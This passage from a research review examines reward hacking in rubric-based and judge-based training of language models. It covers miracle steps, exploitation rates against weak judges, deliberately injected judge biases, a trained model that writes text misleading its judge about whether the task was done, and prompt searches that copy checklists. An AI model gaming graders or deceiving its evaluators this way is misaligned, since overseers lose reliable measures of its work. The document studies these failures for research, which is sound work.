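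A model trained on final answers alone produced many correct answers with invalid derivations. In a "miracle step", the solution jumps from faulty work to the right result. In one example, the model derives x = −827 from a wrong equation, then states the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

Memory probably explains some of these jumps. The team had the model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. If a model can recall an answer, a reward for the final answer does not favor deriving it over recalling it.

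Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on about 9,000 problems, using a different reward each time. The first run rewarded only a correct final answer. In the second, a small scoring model rated the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a checklist for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the checklists, with instructions to accept any valid method, and graded the examples that the scoring model learned from.

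Under the checklist reward, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across the test solutions. Cases where the model ignored a condition, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the share of problems solved rose from 26.7% with the final-answer reward to 62.6% with the checklist reward. The team counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and a derivation that Gemini accepted.

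This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist, because the second reward also drew on Gemini's mathematical ability. Having Gemini grade derivations without a checklist would be a fairer control, but the team considered it too expensive. *AutoRubric* (2026) builds its checklists from steps that recur in a model's own successful solutions, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher. It reports more faithful reasoning on problems with images when the reward covers both these steps and the final answer. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which combining checklist rewards with exact checks worked better than using either alone.

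The checklist reward can still be exploited. Of the solutions that the scoring model gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% had a flawed derivation. Yuan and colleagues argue that their model didn't simply pad its solutions, because longer ones were less likely to be correct. But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so that correlation is weak evidence either way.

### Results that people or exact tests support

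Language-model judges graded most of the results above, and a style bias shared by the training judge and the final grader can distort the comparison in either direction. A model trained on holistic scores has had more opportunity to learn which styles the judge scores highly, so a similar grader would overrate it and hide part of the anchor's benefit. References can make the benefit look larger than it is, because they pass on the style of the strong model that wrote them, and the grader may score that style highly.

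The second problem could affect Shi and colleagues' results, all of which come from language-model graders. Llama scored 53.9 on AlpacaEval after imitating references from DeepSeek-V3 but only 28.7 after imitating references from GPT-4o mini, while its Arena-Hard scores were close, at 42.2 and 40.7. A difference in general quality should have affected both tests. Some feature of DeepSeek's style may therefore raise AlpacaEval scores, and it could account for part of the 5.3-point gain from references. The gain from adding GPT-4o mini's references to self-judging was also uneven, at 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

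Human evidence on BLEU is limited to 120 pairs of answers, which two of the paper's co-authors compared without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so the second annotator may have slightly preferred the model trained with the reward model. The comparison supports saying that BLEU did no obvious harm, but not that it was better.

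Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Scoring required a judge only occasionally, to read off the chosen option. Models trained with checklists scored about 7% higher in relative terms than those trained with unanchored ratings, or 2.5 points higher if the baseline were 35%. That is much less than the 31% gain on HealthBench, though the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

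Among tests with exact scoring, IFEval gives the clearest comparison between a judge with a checklist and the same judge without one. Its programs check requirements such as length and format. Viswanathan and colleagues' starting model averaged 77.3 across the four IFEval measures. Training with the checklist raised the average to 78.6, while training with the judge alone lowered it to 75.2 and training with the two reward models lowered it to about 76. The checklist therefore led the judge alone by 3.4 points, but most of that gap comes from the decline under the judge alone. The team warns that small differences on IFEval are probably noise, which could include the checklist's 1.3-point gain over the starting model. Programs also supplied part of the checklist reward for this kind of requirement.

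In the maths study, human experts checked Gemini's verdicts on derivations. The verdicts closely matched the experts' own, with an F1 score of 0.90 (a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), and showed no bias towards the checklist-trained model. The fall in miracle steps is therefore more credible than most results graded by a language model.

Final answers, which can be checked without a judge, also improved. The share of AIME problems with at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, but that measure is easy to satisfy by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On all four maths tests, the checklist-trained model also gave more correct final answers with far fewer attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

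## Training runs checked by stronger judges

A trained model's score can rise because its answers improve or because it earns credit that a better judge wouldn't give. Comparing finished models doesn't show when during training the score and the quality of the answers diverge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses three check judges to grade answers throughout four training runs.

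### Four runs with weak and strong training judges

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt came with its own checklist from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written checklists. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the training judge, and an otherwise identical run used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI.

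Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to 300 new prompts per subject. They used the same checklists and instructions as the training judge, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must come from how the judges apply the items, not from which items are on the list.

Before training, the team compared each judge with the majority of the panel on the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o mini agreed on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The paper gives the weak judge's false positives as 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training judges, repeats these figures. They are shares of all items, so they are easy to misread as false-positive rates, which usually count only the items that the answer doesn't meet.

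The untrained model met about 29% of the medical checklists by weight, according to the panel. If the same share applies to the number of items, 71 of every 100 were unmet. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 of those 71, or about 15%, and missed 6.8 of the 29 that were met. So about a third of the roughly 32 items it credited were unmet, even before training. For the strong judge, the estimated share of credited items that were unmet is about 16%.

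### The exploitation rate

To see what training adds, the team looked only at new credit. Let $N_k(t)$ be 1 if the training judge credits item $k$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_k(t)$ be 1 if all three check judges reject the item at checkpoint $t$, and let $w_k$ be its weight. The exploitation rate is

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)\, J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)}$$

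where the sums cover every item for every test prompt.

Suppose that at one checkpoint the training judge credits a Moon answer only for mentioning the lit half and for not blaming the Earth's shadow. At the next checkpoint it also credits the items about the changing share, worth 4 points, and the Moon's position, worth 1. If all three check judges reject the 4-point credit and accept the 1-point credit, the exploitation rate is 4/5, or 80%. If one of the three accepts both, the rate is 0. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure cautious. The two items that the training judge had already credited don't count, even if it was wrong about them.

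With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The team repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For both, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

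A rise in false credit is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes ordinary mistakes will give some false credit whether or not the model has learned anything about them. The strong judge's rate in medicine is close to the 16% estimated above for the untrained model's answers. A flat rate near the judge's usual share of errors gives little reason to think that training taught the model to exploit those errors, though the paper describes the result as exploitation that a stronger judge reduces but doesn't eliminate.

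The study found more false credits as training went on, so the rise in their rate can't be mainly due to a fall in total new credit. Such a fall could raise the rate whenever real improvement slows down. For example, if a model gains 100 points of new credit early on, 39 of them false, and 40 points later, 26 of them false, the rate goes from 39% to 65% while the amount of false credit falls.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. In the science run, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to a peak of 0.36 and ended slightly lower. Although the weak judge gave some false credit, the models did improve by the panel's checklist scores, finishing well above their starting point in medicine and somewhat above it in science.

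HealthBench is a partly independent check because physicians wrote its items and a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. When the medical model was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (25% according to the paper's text, but 19% according to its table of scores). When it was trained with the strong judge, its score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly flat.

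To test the panel itself, the researchers compared each judge with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using answers from older GPT-4 models. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, matching the experts as well as the panel did, so there is no strong reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. There is more reason to trust the panel over the weak judge, though the gap of three to seven points is modest.

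### A warning sign without a check judge

Running three leading models on every item is expensive, so the team also tested a measure that needs only the model in training. The model first writes answers with the checklist in its prompt. The measure then compares how likely the model is to write those same answers with and without the checklist:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right]$$

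Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of an answer, averaged over its tokens. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the checklist.

Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. In the weak runs, $\Delta$ peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. A developer could have used $\Delta$ to decide when to stop, but couldn't use it to detect an incomplete checklist, because it measures progress towards answers that suit that checklist.

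In the same test, putting the checklist in the prompt raised the untrained medical model's score with the panel from 0.25 to 0.75. No checkpoint in the weak medical run came close to 0.75 without seeing the items. Many items state the fact that the answer should include, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, so a model that sees the item can copy the fact. A model in training doesn't see the items and has to guess what they might require, which encourages it to cover as much as possible.

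### Three kinds of false credit

To find out how the training judges went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations for all 53,447 false credits from the four runs and write a sentence about the cause of each. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories.

In 36% of cases, an item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, the Moon item about seeing "a changing share of the lit half as the Moon orbits" has two parts. An answer that says only that we see more of the lit half on some nights than on others leaves out the orbit, but a lenient judge might still credit it.

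In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. Suppose an answer says that at full moon we see the whole lit half. A reader who knows the geometry can infer that the Moon is on the opposite side of the Earth from the Sun, but the item requires the answer to state the Moon's position.

The remaining 29% were loose matches, in which the answer was on the right topic or used a related idea but didn't make the required claim. For example, the fluent wrong answer about the Moon describes a sunlit face that changes shape during an orbit, so a judge that checks only the topic could credit the item about the changing share even though the answer gives the wrong cause.

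Loose matching comes closest to surface matching as defined earlier, though the model had no access to the items and so couldn't deliberately copy them. It could still learn to mention many plausible subtopics, some of which would happen to resemble an item. The proportions of the three kinds of error hardly changed during training, which suggests that the model produced more near misses of every kind. If it had learned to exploit one particular loophole, that kind of error should have become more common relative to the others.

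The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the types of false credit occurred in similar proportions. That similarity may partly reflect the method. The instructions to GPT-5.4 presupposed that the training judge had been fooled, and GPT-5.4 was one of the three judges that had rejected the items. Some of the cases involving implied content could equally be disagreements about how strict to be. For example, an expert reader might accept an answer about the fully lit Moon as sufficient.

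Better judges still get many such cases wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed checklist items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56%, little better than guessing, to 85%.

### Items applied well on an incomplete list

The three check judges also compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts, once with the checklists and once without them. With the checklists, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without them they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%.

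The training judge's mistakes can't explain this reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. The difference must come from what they had been told to look for. Without a checklist, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall score. The team also compared the two models on HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Untrained model, medical prompts | Trained model, medical prompts | Change, medical prompts | Change, HealthBench prompts |
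|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. If these ratings are right, the losses on other qualities outweighed the gain on the listed ones, as in the earlier calculation for an incomplete anchor with $k$ above 1.

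The team attributes this to the checklists mostly rewarding answers for containing things. When a language model sorted 12,956 items from the 500 medical checklists, items checking that something was present carried 90.2% of the weight, and items checking that something was absent carried 8.6%. The Moon checklist is more balanced, at 80% and 20%. The imbalance is understandable, because listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

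Training raised the share of presence items met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add such advice to nearly any medical answer without knowing more about the question. Items that call for a specific fact, which made up about half of the total weight, improved by only 12.5 points.

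The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters (roughly 350 to 950 words), and they contained more factual claims and more false claims. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence items tended to give longer answers, with a correlation of 0.53. The number of absence items met was not related to answer length.

A better training judge reduced the damage in both subjects:

| Training run | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating without a checklist |
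|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times as long | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times as long | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times as long | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times as long | −0.31 |

(The −0.95 comes from a separate comparison and differs slightly from the −1.02 that the three judges gave together.) *Checking the Checkers* concludes from this study that a better judge doesn't fix a badly specified checklist. That is fair, but the better judge removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Part of the apparent problem with the checklist may therefore come from how the judge applies it.

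### Whether the answers really got worse

The judges without a checklist still had described scales. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This wording favored the shorter of two imperfect answers. Recent judges may do so anyway, since the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down padded answers. Some of the fall in the overall rating could therefore come from a stylistic preference for brevity.

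The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to style, but the other evidence is mixed. As the trained model improved on presence items, it made more false claims in total, but they did not make up a larger share of its claims. It seems to make more mistakes mainly because it says more. Some readers may accept that in exchange for broader coverage, but a false claim still harms anyone who acts on it.

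The panel's checklist verdicts also conflict with its ratings. On items requiring an answer to be free of errors, the panel's pass rate rose slightly after training, from 36.2% to 39.1%. But when the same models had to count false claims, they rated correctness lower after training. A judge that marks a long list of items at once may not search carefully for mistakes. If so, adding items that require the absence of errors to a checklist would help less than their weight suggests.

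The role of the imbalance between presence and absence items is less certain than the fall in ratings, because no run used a checklist with a different balance. The team describes its evidence as correlational. HealthBench's checklists are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence items and 22.5% on absence items, but this can't explain the smaller losses on HealthBench prompts, because neither the training nor the ratings in the table used those checklists. The paper treats the smaller losses as consistent with the better balance, but a more likely reason is that the answers to those prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

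HealthBench scores also cast some doubt on the claim that the model got worse. Under the strong judge, they rose by nearly half and then held steady, even though HealthBench deducts points for harmful or incorrect content. But HealthBench has many more items about completeness than about communication, so it rewards much the same habit that the judges without a checklist penalized. Neither result settles whether the model got worse. Blind comparisons by doctors or patients would give better evidence, as would having judges compare answers of equal length, but the study includes neither.

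Finally, the team ran each setting only once because of the cost of computing. The results account well for differences between prompts, but a second run of the same setting might have produced a different result. Holistic quality declined in all four runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the change. The size of the gap between any two runs is less certain. *Rubric Dropout*, which changes the checklist during training, tests the cause more directly.

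### A bias added on purpose

Ordinary training runs don't reveal which of a judge's preferences the model has found. The experiment with added bonuses by Wang and colleagues, introduced at the start of this report, avoids that problem. Their test environment, CHERRL, combines the score of a judge that has a checklist with a bonus for one feature:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

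Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary checklist score between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The main runs used $\alpha = 0.5$. The model received only the total, while the researchers could follow both parts. To check the clean score, two of them graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

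They tried four features on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench questions, which gave eight settings. The model exploited the bonus in six:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Kindly phrases | none seen | not given |
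| HealthBench | Kindly phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Rigid format | none seen | not given |

The team set the start at the first step where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result. The 12 results were close together for most settings, but for the format bonus they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the feature spread gradually.

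The odds ratio measures how the feature was related to good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If $T$ means that an answer has a clean score above 0.5, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(b=1 \mid T)\,/\,P(b=0 \mid T)}{P(b=1 \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,P(b=0 \mid \text{not } T)}$$

If 2% of good answers and 4% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.5. Rewarding good answers then discourages self-praise, and the bonus has to outweigh that effect. When a feature's ratio is near 1, the bonus has no such effect to outweigh. Within each task, features with higher ratios spread earlier.

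Three features per task is a small number, and the ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is. A phrase found in one answer in a thousand can have the same ratio as one found in a third of answers, but training can only reinforce what the model writes. The team suspects that rarity explains the two settings without exploitation, because kindly phrases seldom occur in instruction-following tasks and the rigid format seldom suits medical answers. Longer runs might well have produced different results.

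The model also began to exploit larger bonuses sooner. On HealthBench, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words at step 133 with $\alpha = 0.3$, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. For the format bonus, the corresponding steps were 316, 301 and 262. Once the format had started to spread, however, its share of answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. This fits the earlier finding that the model had trouble producing that format at all.

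Added bonuses don't show how large the biases of ordinary judges are, so they can't show how often models exploit them. A bonus of 0.5 is half of a perfect score, and the second judge awards it every time it detects the feature. A natural preference is probably weaker and less consistent, which should make it harder to find. But a real judge may have dozens of preferences, and an optimizer needs to find only one.

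CHERRL also doesn't test whether a checklist reduces style preferences. The bonus is added to the checklist score, so even a well-written item can't block it. The runs do show that a checklist doesn't protect against a bias that enters the total reward separately.

Another judge's scores sometimes did not show the damage. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, where programs check whether answers follow instructions, compared with 33.3 after the same training without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The team suspects that the comparing judge favored habits the model had learned from the bonus.

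Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find when exploitation starts. They gave it the answers, checklists and total scores, but not the separate parts of the reward. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off from the reference by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual format run. Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps separately missed exploitation in three of the six runs. The evaluation covered only runs with exploitation, so we don't know how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

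### When training misleads the check judge too

A gap between the training judge and a check judge is useful only if the check judge doesn't share the training judge's weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the gap closed for the wrong reason. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the check judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models as training judges on about 164,000 answers it had scored. Some of these training judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

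All of the models trained with the immediate judges eventually exploited them. Their training scores approached the maximum of 9, while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them rose and then fell. Using a larger immediate judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so these runs had succeeded by the usual test.

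The best-known of these models, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to write text that misled the judge about whether the model had done the task. The researchers read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy in all of them. The judge's instructions already warned it about manipulative answers, and several stronger warnings didn't help. The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 preferred them to a much stronger model's answers about 90% of the time. Models trained from two Qwen starting points did not do as well on those tasks.

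The main judges in this study had no anchor and gave a single score from 0 to 9 under general rules about following the instruction, accuracy and harmlessness. The result is therefore a warning about check judges in general, not evidence that anchored rewards fail in this way.

One further experiment used criteria as an anchor. GPT-OSS-120B wrote criteria specific to each instruction, and a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge received them both during its own training and while it supplied rewards. Before the judge was trained, the criteria raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 41.7 to 60.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. After training, they raised it only from 87.8 to 89.7. Models trained against the judge with criteria still exploited it, and the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell as before.

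That final agreement of 89.7 is close to the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 89.3, yet the two judges led to opposite results under the check judge. Agreement on ordinary answers again did not predict the result of training. The experiment is also a limited test of checklists, because the judge still gave one overall score instead of separate verdicts for a program to add up. The team also didn't try the criteria with a reasoning judge.

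A failure can be harder to detect when the training judge reasons like the check judge. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges to imitate the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the check judge, as well as its scores, so they may have picked up its weaknesses. This probably made the check judge easier to mislead. When the team trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, models exploited them in the ordinary way, and the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the models fell.

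Even having the judge write its own reference answer gave uncertain protection. On Arena-Hard's set of hard prompts, GPT-4.1 must write its own answer before comparing the two responses. The Llama model scored 39.1% on these prompts and 89.6% on creative writing, where the judge writes no answer. But the two sets also differ in their tasks and in the models it competed against. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts under the same procedure. In one published example, GPT-4.1 read the misleading text before writing its own answer, which then followed the text's false account of the task. A reference written before the judge sees any response would avoid this particular problem.

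## Prompt and text search without training

Searches over prompts and answers leave the model's weights unchanged and usually need far fewer graded answers than reinforcement learning. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt optimizer with reinforcement learning on six tasks. With the small model Qwen3 8B, the optimizer used 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task (a rollout is one run of the system plus its grading), while reinforcement learning used 24,000. The average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with the optimizer and to 48.9 with reinforcement learning.

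A developer can also read the new prompt and delete, for example, a line that tells the model to sound certain. But reading a prompt doesn't always reveal its effect. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the search to look for harmful prompts, it found one that only added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on competition maths problems fell from 76% to 10%, because most responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

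Selecting among drafts is more predictable than changing the prompt. Keeping the best of 16 drafts makes any given answer at most 16 times as likely. Limiting the length of a prompt does not guarantee a similar limit on its effect. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, one line can change a model's behavior substantially, while a long addition may have little effect.

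### One round of prompt rewriting

Suppose a developer wants a model to explain everyday science to beginners. The developer has 100 questions, each with its own checklist, and sets some aside for validation. The starting prompt is "Explain the answer to a beginner." One round of GEPA then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool. Only prompts that lead on at least one validation question are eligible, and those that lead on more questions have a better chance.
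2. The model uses this prompt to answer a few of the other questions. A feedback function returns a score and a comment for each answer.
3. A language model, called the reflector here, reads the prompt, the answers, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
4. The model answers the same questions with the new prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the new prompt.
5. If the score does rise, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on all the validation questions.

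When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation questions.

The third step has no counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only the score. GEPA also instructs the reflector to collect niche facts about the task and put them in the prompt, because the model may not have them later. This makes sense for a company's house rules, but if the comments quote a checklist, some of those facts are the answers to the training questions.

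### Three ways an anchor reaches the optimizer

An anchor can influence a search through the score, through the judge's explanation, or through items and references quoted in the feedback. For the fluent wrong answer about the Moon, the optimizer might receive any of these:

| Channel | What the optimizer receives |
|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.4 |
| Judge's explanation | The answer gives the cause of eclipses, not of phases. |
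| Quoted item | Not met: "Says that we see a changing share of the lit half as the Moon orbits" (4 points) |

An optimizer that sees only the score has to find what the checklist rewards by trial and error. An explanation identifies the mistake and may reveal part of the anchor. A quoted checklist item gives the optimizer the exact wording that earns the points, and a quoted reference answer gives it a complete answer to imitate.

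GEPA's feedback function can use all three channels, and Agrawal and colleagues list failed checklist items among the details a comment may include. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a similar process for single answers, in which a model uses feedback based on selected criteria to revise its response to a health question.

GEPA's results on IFBench, the instruction-following test, hint at how well quoted requirements generalize. The comments named the requirements each answer had met or missed, and the final test used 58 new ones. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 47.8 to 52.7, but Qwen3 8B's only from 36.9 to 38.6. A variant that also merges prompts lowered Qwen's score to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute such losses to how they divided the budget between rewriting and merging. The merged prompt might also have overfit the old requirements, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.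 Programs can check these requirements, so the test doesn't show what happens with a lenient judge.

### Learning the skill or copying the list

After a few rounds, the reflector might write this prompt:

> Start with the cause and connect it, step by step, to what the reader can see. Before you finish, check that you haven't given the cause of a different event.

It might instead write this one:

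> Say that the Sun lights half of the Moon. Say that we see a changing share of the lit half as the Moon orbits. Say where the Moon stands at a named phase. Never mention the Earth's shadow.

The second prompt should earn full marks on the Moon question and may score higher than the first. It doesn't help with a question about rainbows, and it would ruin an answer about lunar eclipses, which the Earth's shadow does cause. GEPA's validation questions should reveal this, because the prompt would raise the score on one question and lower it or leave it unchanged on the others. They are less likely to reveal it if every question shares the same checklist, since copying the checklist's wording would then raise the score on all of them.

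Copying can also work on new questions if the judge has the same weakness on all of them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case from contract review in which a judge compared an agent's reason for flagging a clause with the reason a human reviewer had written. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a formula full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

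This is the closest example of surface matching in a prompt search, but the evidence is thin. The compliance tests listed in the paper have at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases. Some of the rise may also have been deserved. Wahi reports that this kind of judge had failed a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase. If many early failures were like that, the formula partly corrected the judge's mistakes, and precision at finding clauses wouldn't reflect that correction.

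A wrong reference caused clearer damage in the same project. A software error had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked the required tax clauses, so the judge counted the agent's correct warning as a mistake. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which affected every later contract. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges often follow a wrong reference when grading an answer.

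Learning the form of a reference can also be harmless. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA with a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems scored by exact match with a reference. The score rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer and to follow the references' conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals. Answers that had failed only because of their form now matched, so at least part of the gain came from formatting rather than better maths.

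Trying a prompt on a different model partially tests whether the prompt describes a general skill. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found much weaker transfer. A prompt optimized for DeepSeek-V3.2 raised that model's algebra score from 91.7% to 100%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with handwritten prompts on both tests. A prompt that exploits the judge could still pass this check if the same judge graded both models.

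### Essays revised for a judge with criteria

An older experiment showed that a judge's scores and human ratings can diverge over a few revisions of a text. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 human-written college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. Both roles received the same criteria for grammar, depth, detail and style. The judge scored each criterion from 1 to 10 and gave an overall score, using general descriptions and scored sample essays as a guide.

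The judge scored an essay and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and they repeated this five times. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 series of essays per model. Three human raters scored each essay using the same criteria, and no rater saw two essays from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters scored the original essays similarly, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher. The judge's scores levelled off near the end, while the human scores fell at the last revision. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, human scores stopped improving after the first revision or declined in the last few. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later essays rose. The paper presents these scores as graphs, which show the direction of the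 gap more clearly than its size.

The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The scores from a separate GPT-3.5 judge, which received the same criteria but no history, stayed close to the human scores.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge were susceptible to the same shortcuts because they were the same model. The judge without history was also the same model, so that can't be the whole explanation. Seeing its earlier advice might bias a judge toward scoring the revision higher, but this doesn't explain why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the author only one. The cause remains uncertain. Every judge had the criteria, so the experiment shows that criteria didn't prevent the drift,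 but not whether they reduced it.

Later work moved from essays to faulty instructions and longer searches. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) gives a model criteria with a loophole, such as a reward for an irrelevant keyword, and proposes that the model correct the criteria before answering again. In the GEPA runs in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded answers from 0 to 5 and was also the reflector, with a limit of 500 calls. Using one model for both roles recreates part of Pan and colleagues' set-up, and checking for the same drift would require a different judge.

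### Choosing drafts with a checklist

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of selection. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 200 medical and 200 science questions. For each question, a judge chose the best of 4, 8, 20 or 40 drafts. The judge read the whole checklist and gave one score from 0 to 100, using a scale that described what several of the scores meant. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the chosen answer item by item.

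The chosen drafts beat a single draft in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and number of drafts. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 drafts to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2. If scores were normally distributed and quality accounted for a constant share of their variation, the gain would grow by a factor of about 2.1. So there is no sign that the judge's errors cancelled a growing share of the gain, at least up to 40 drafts.

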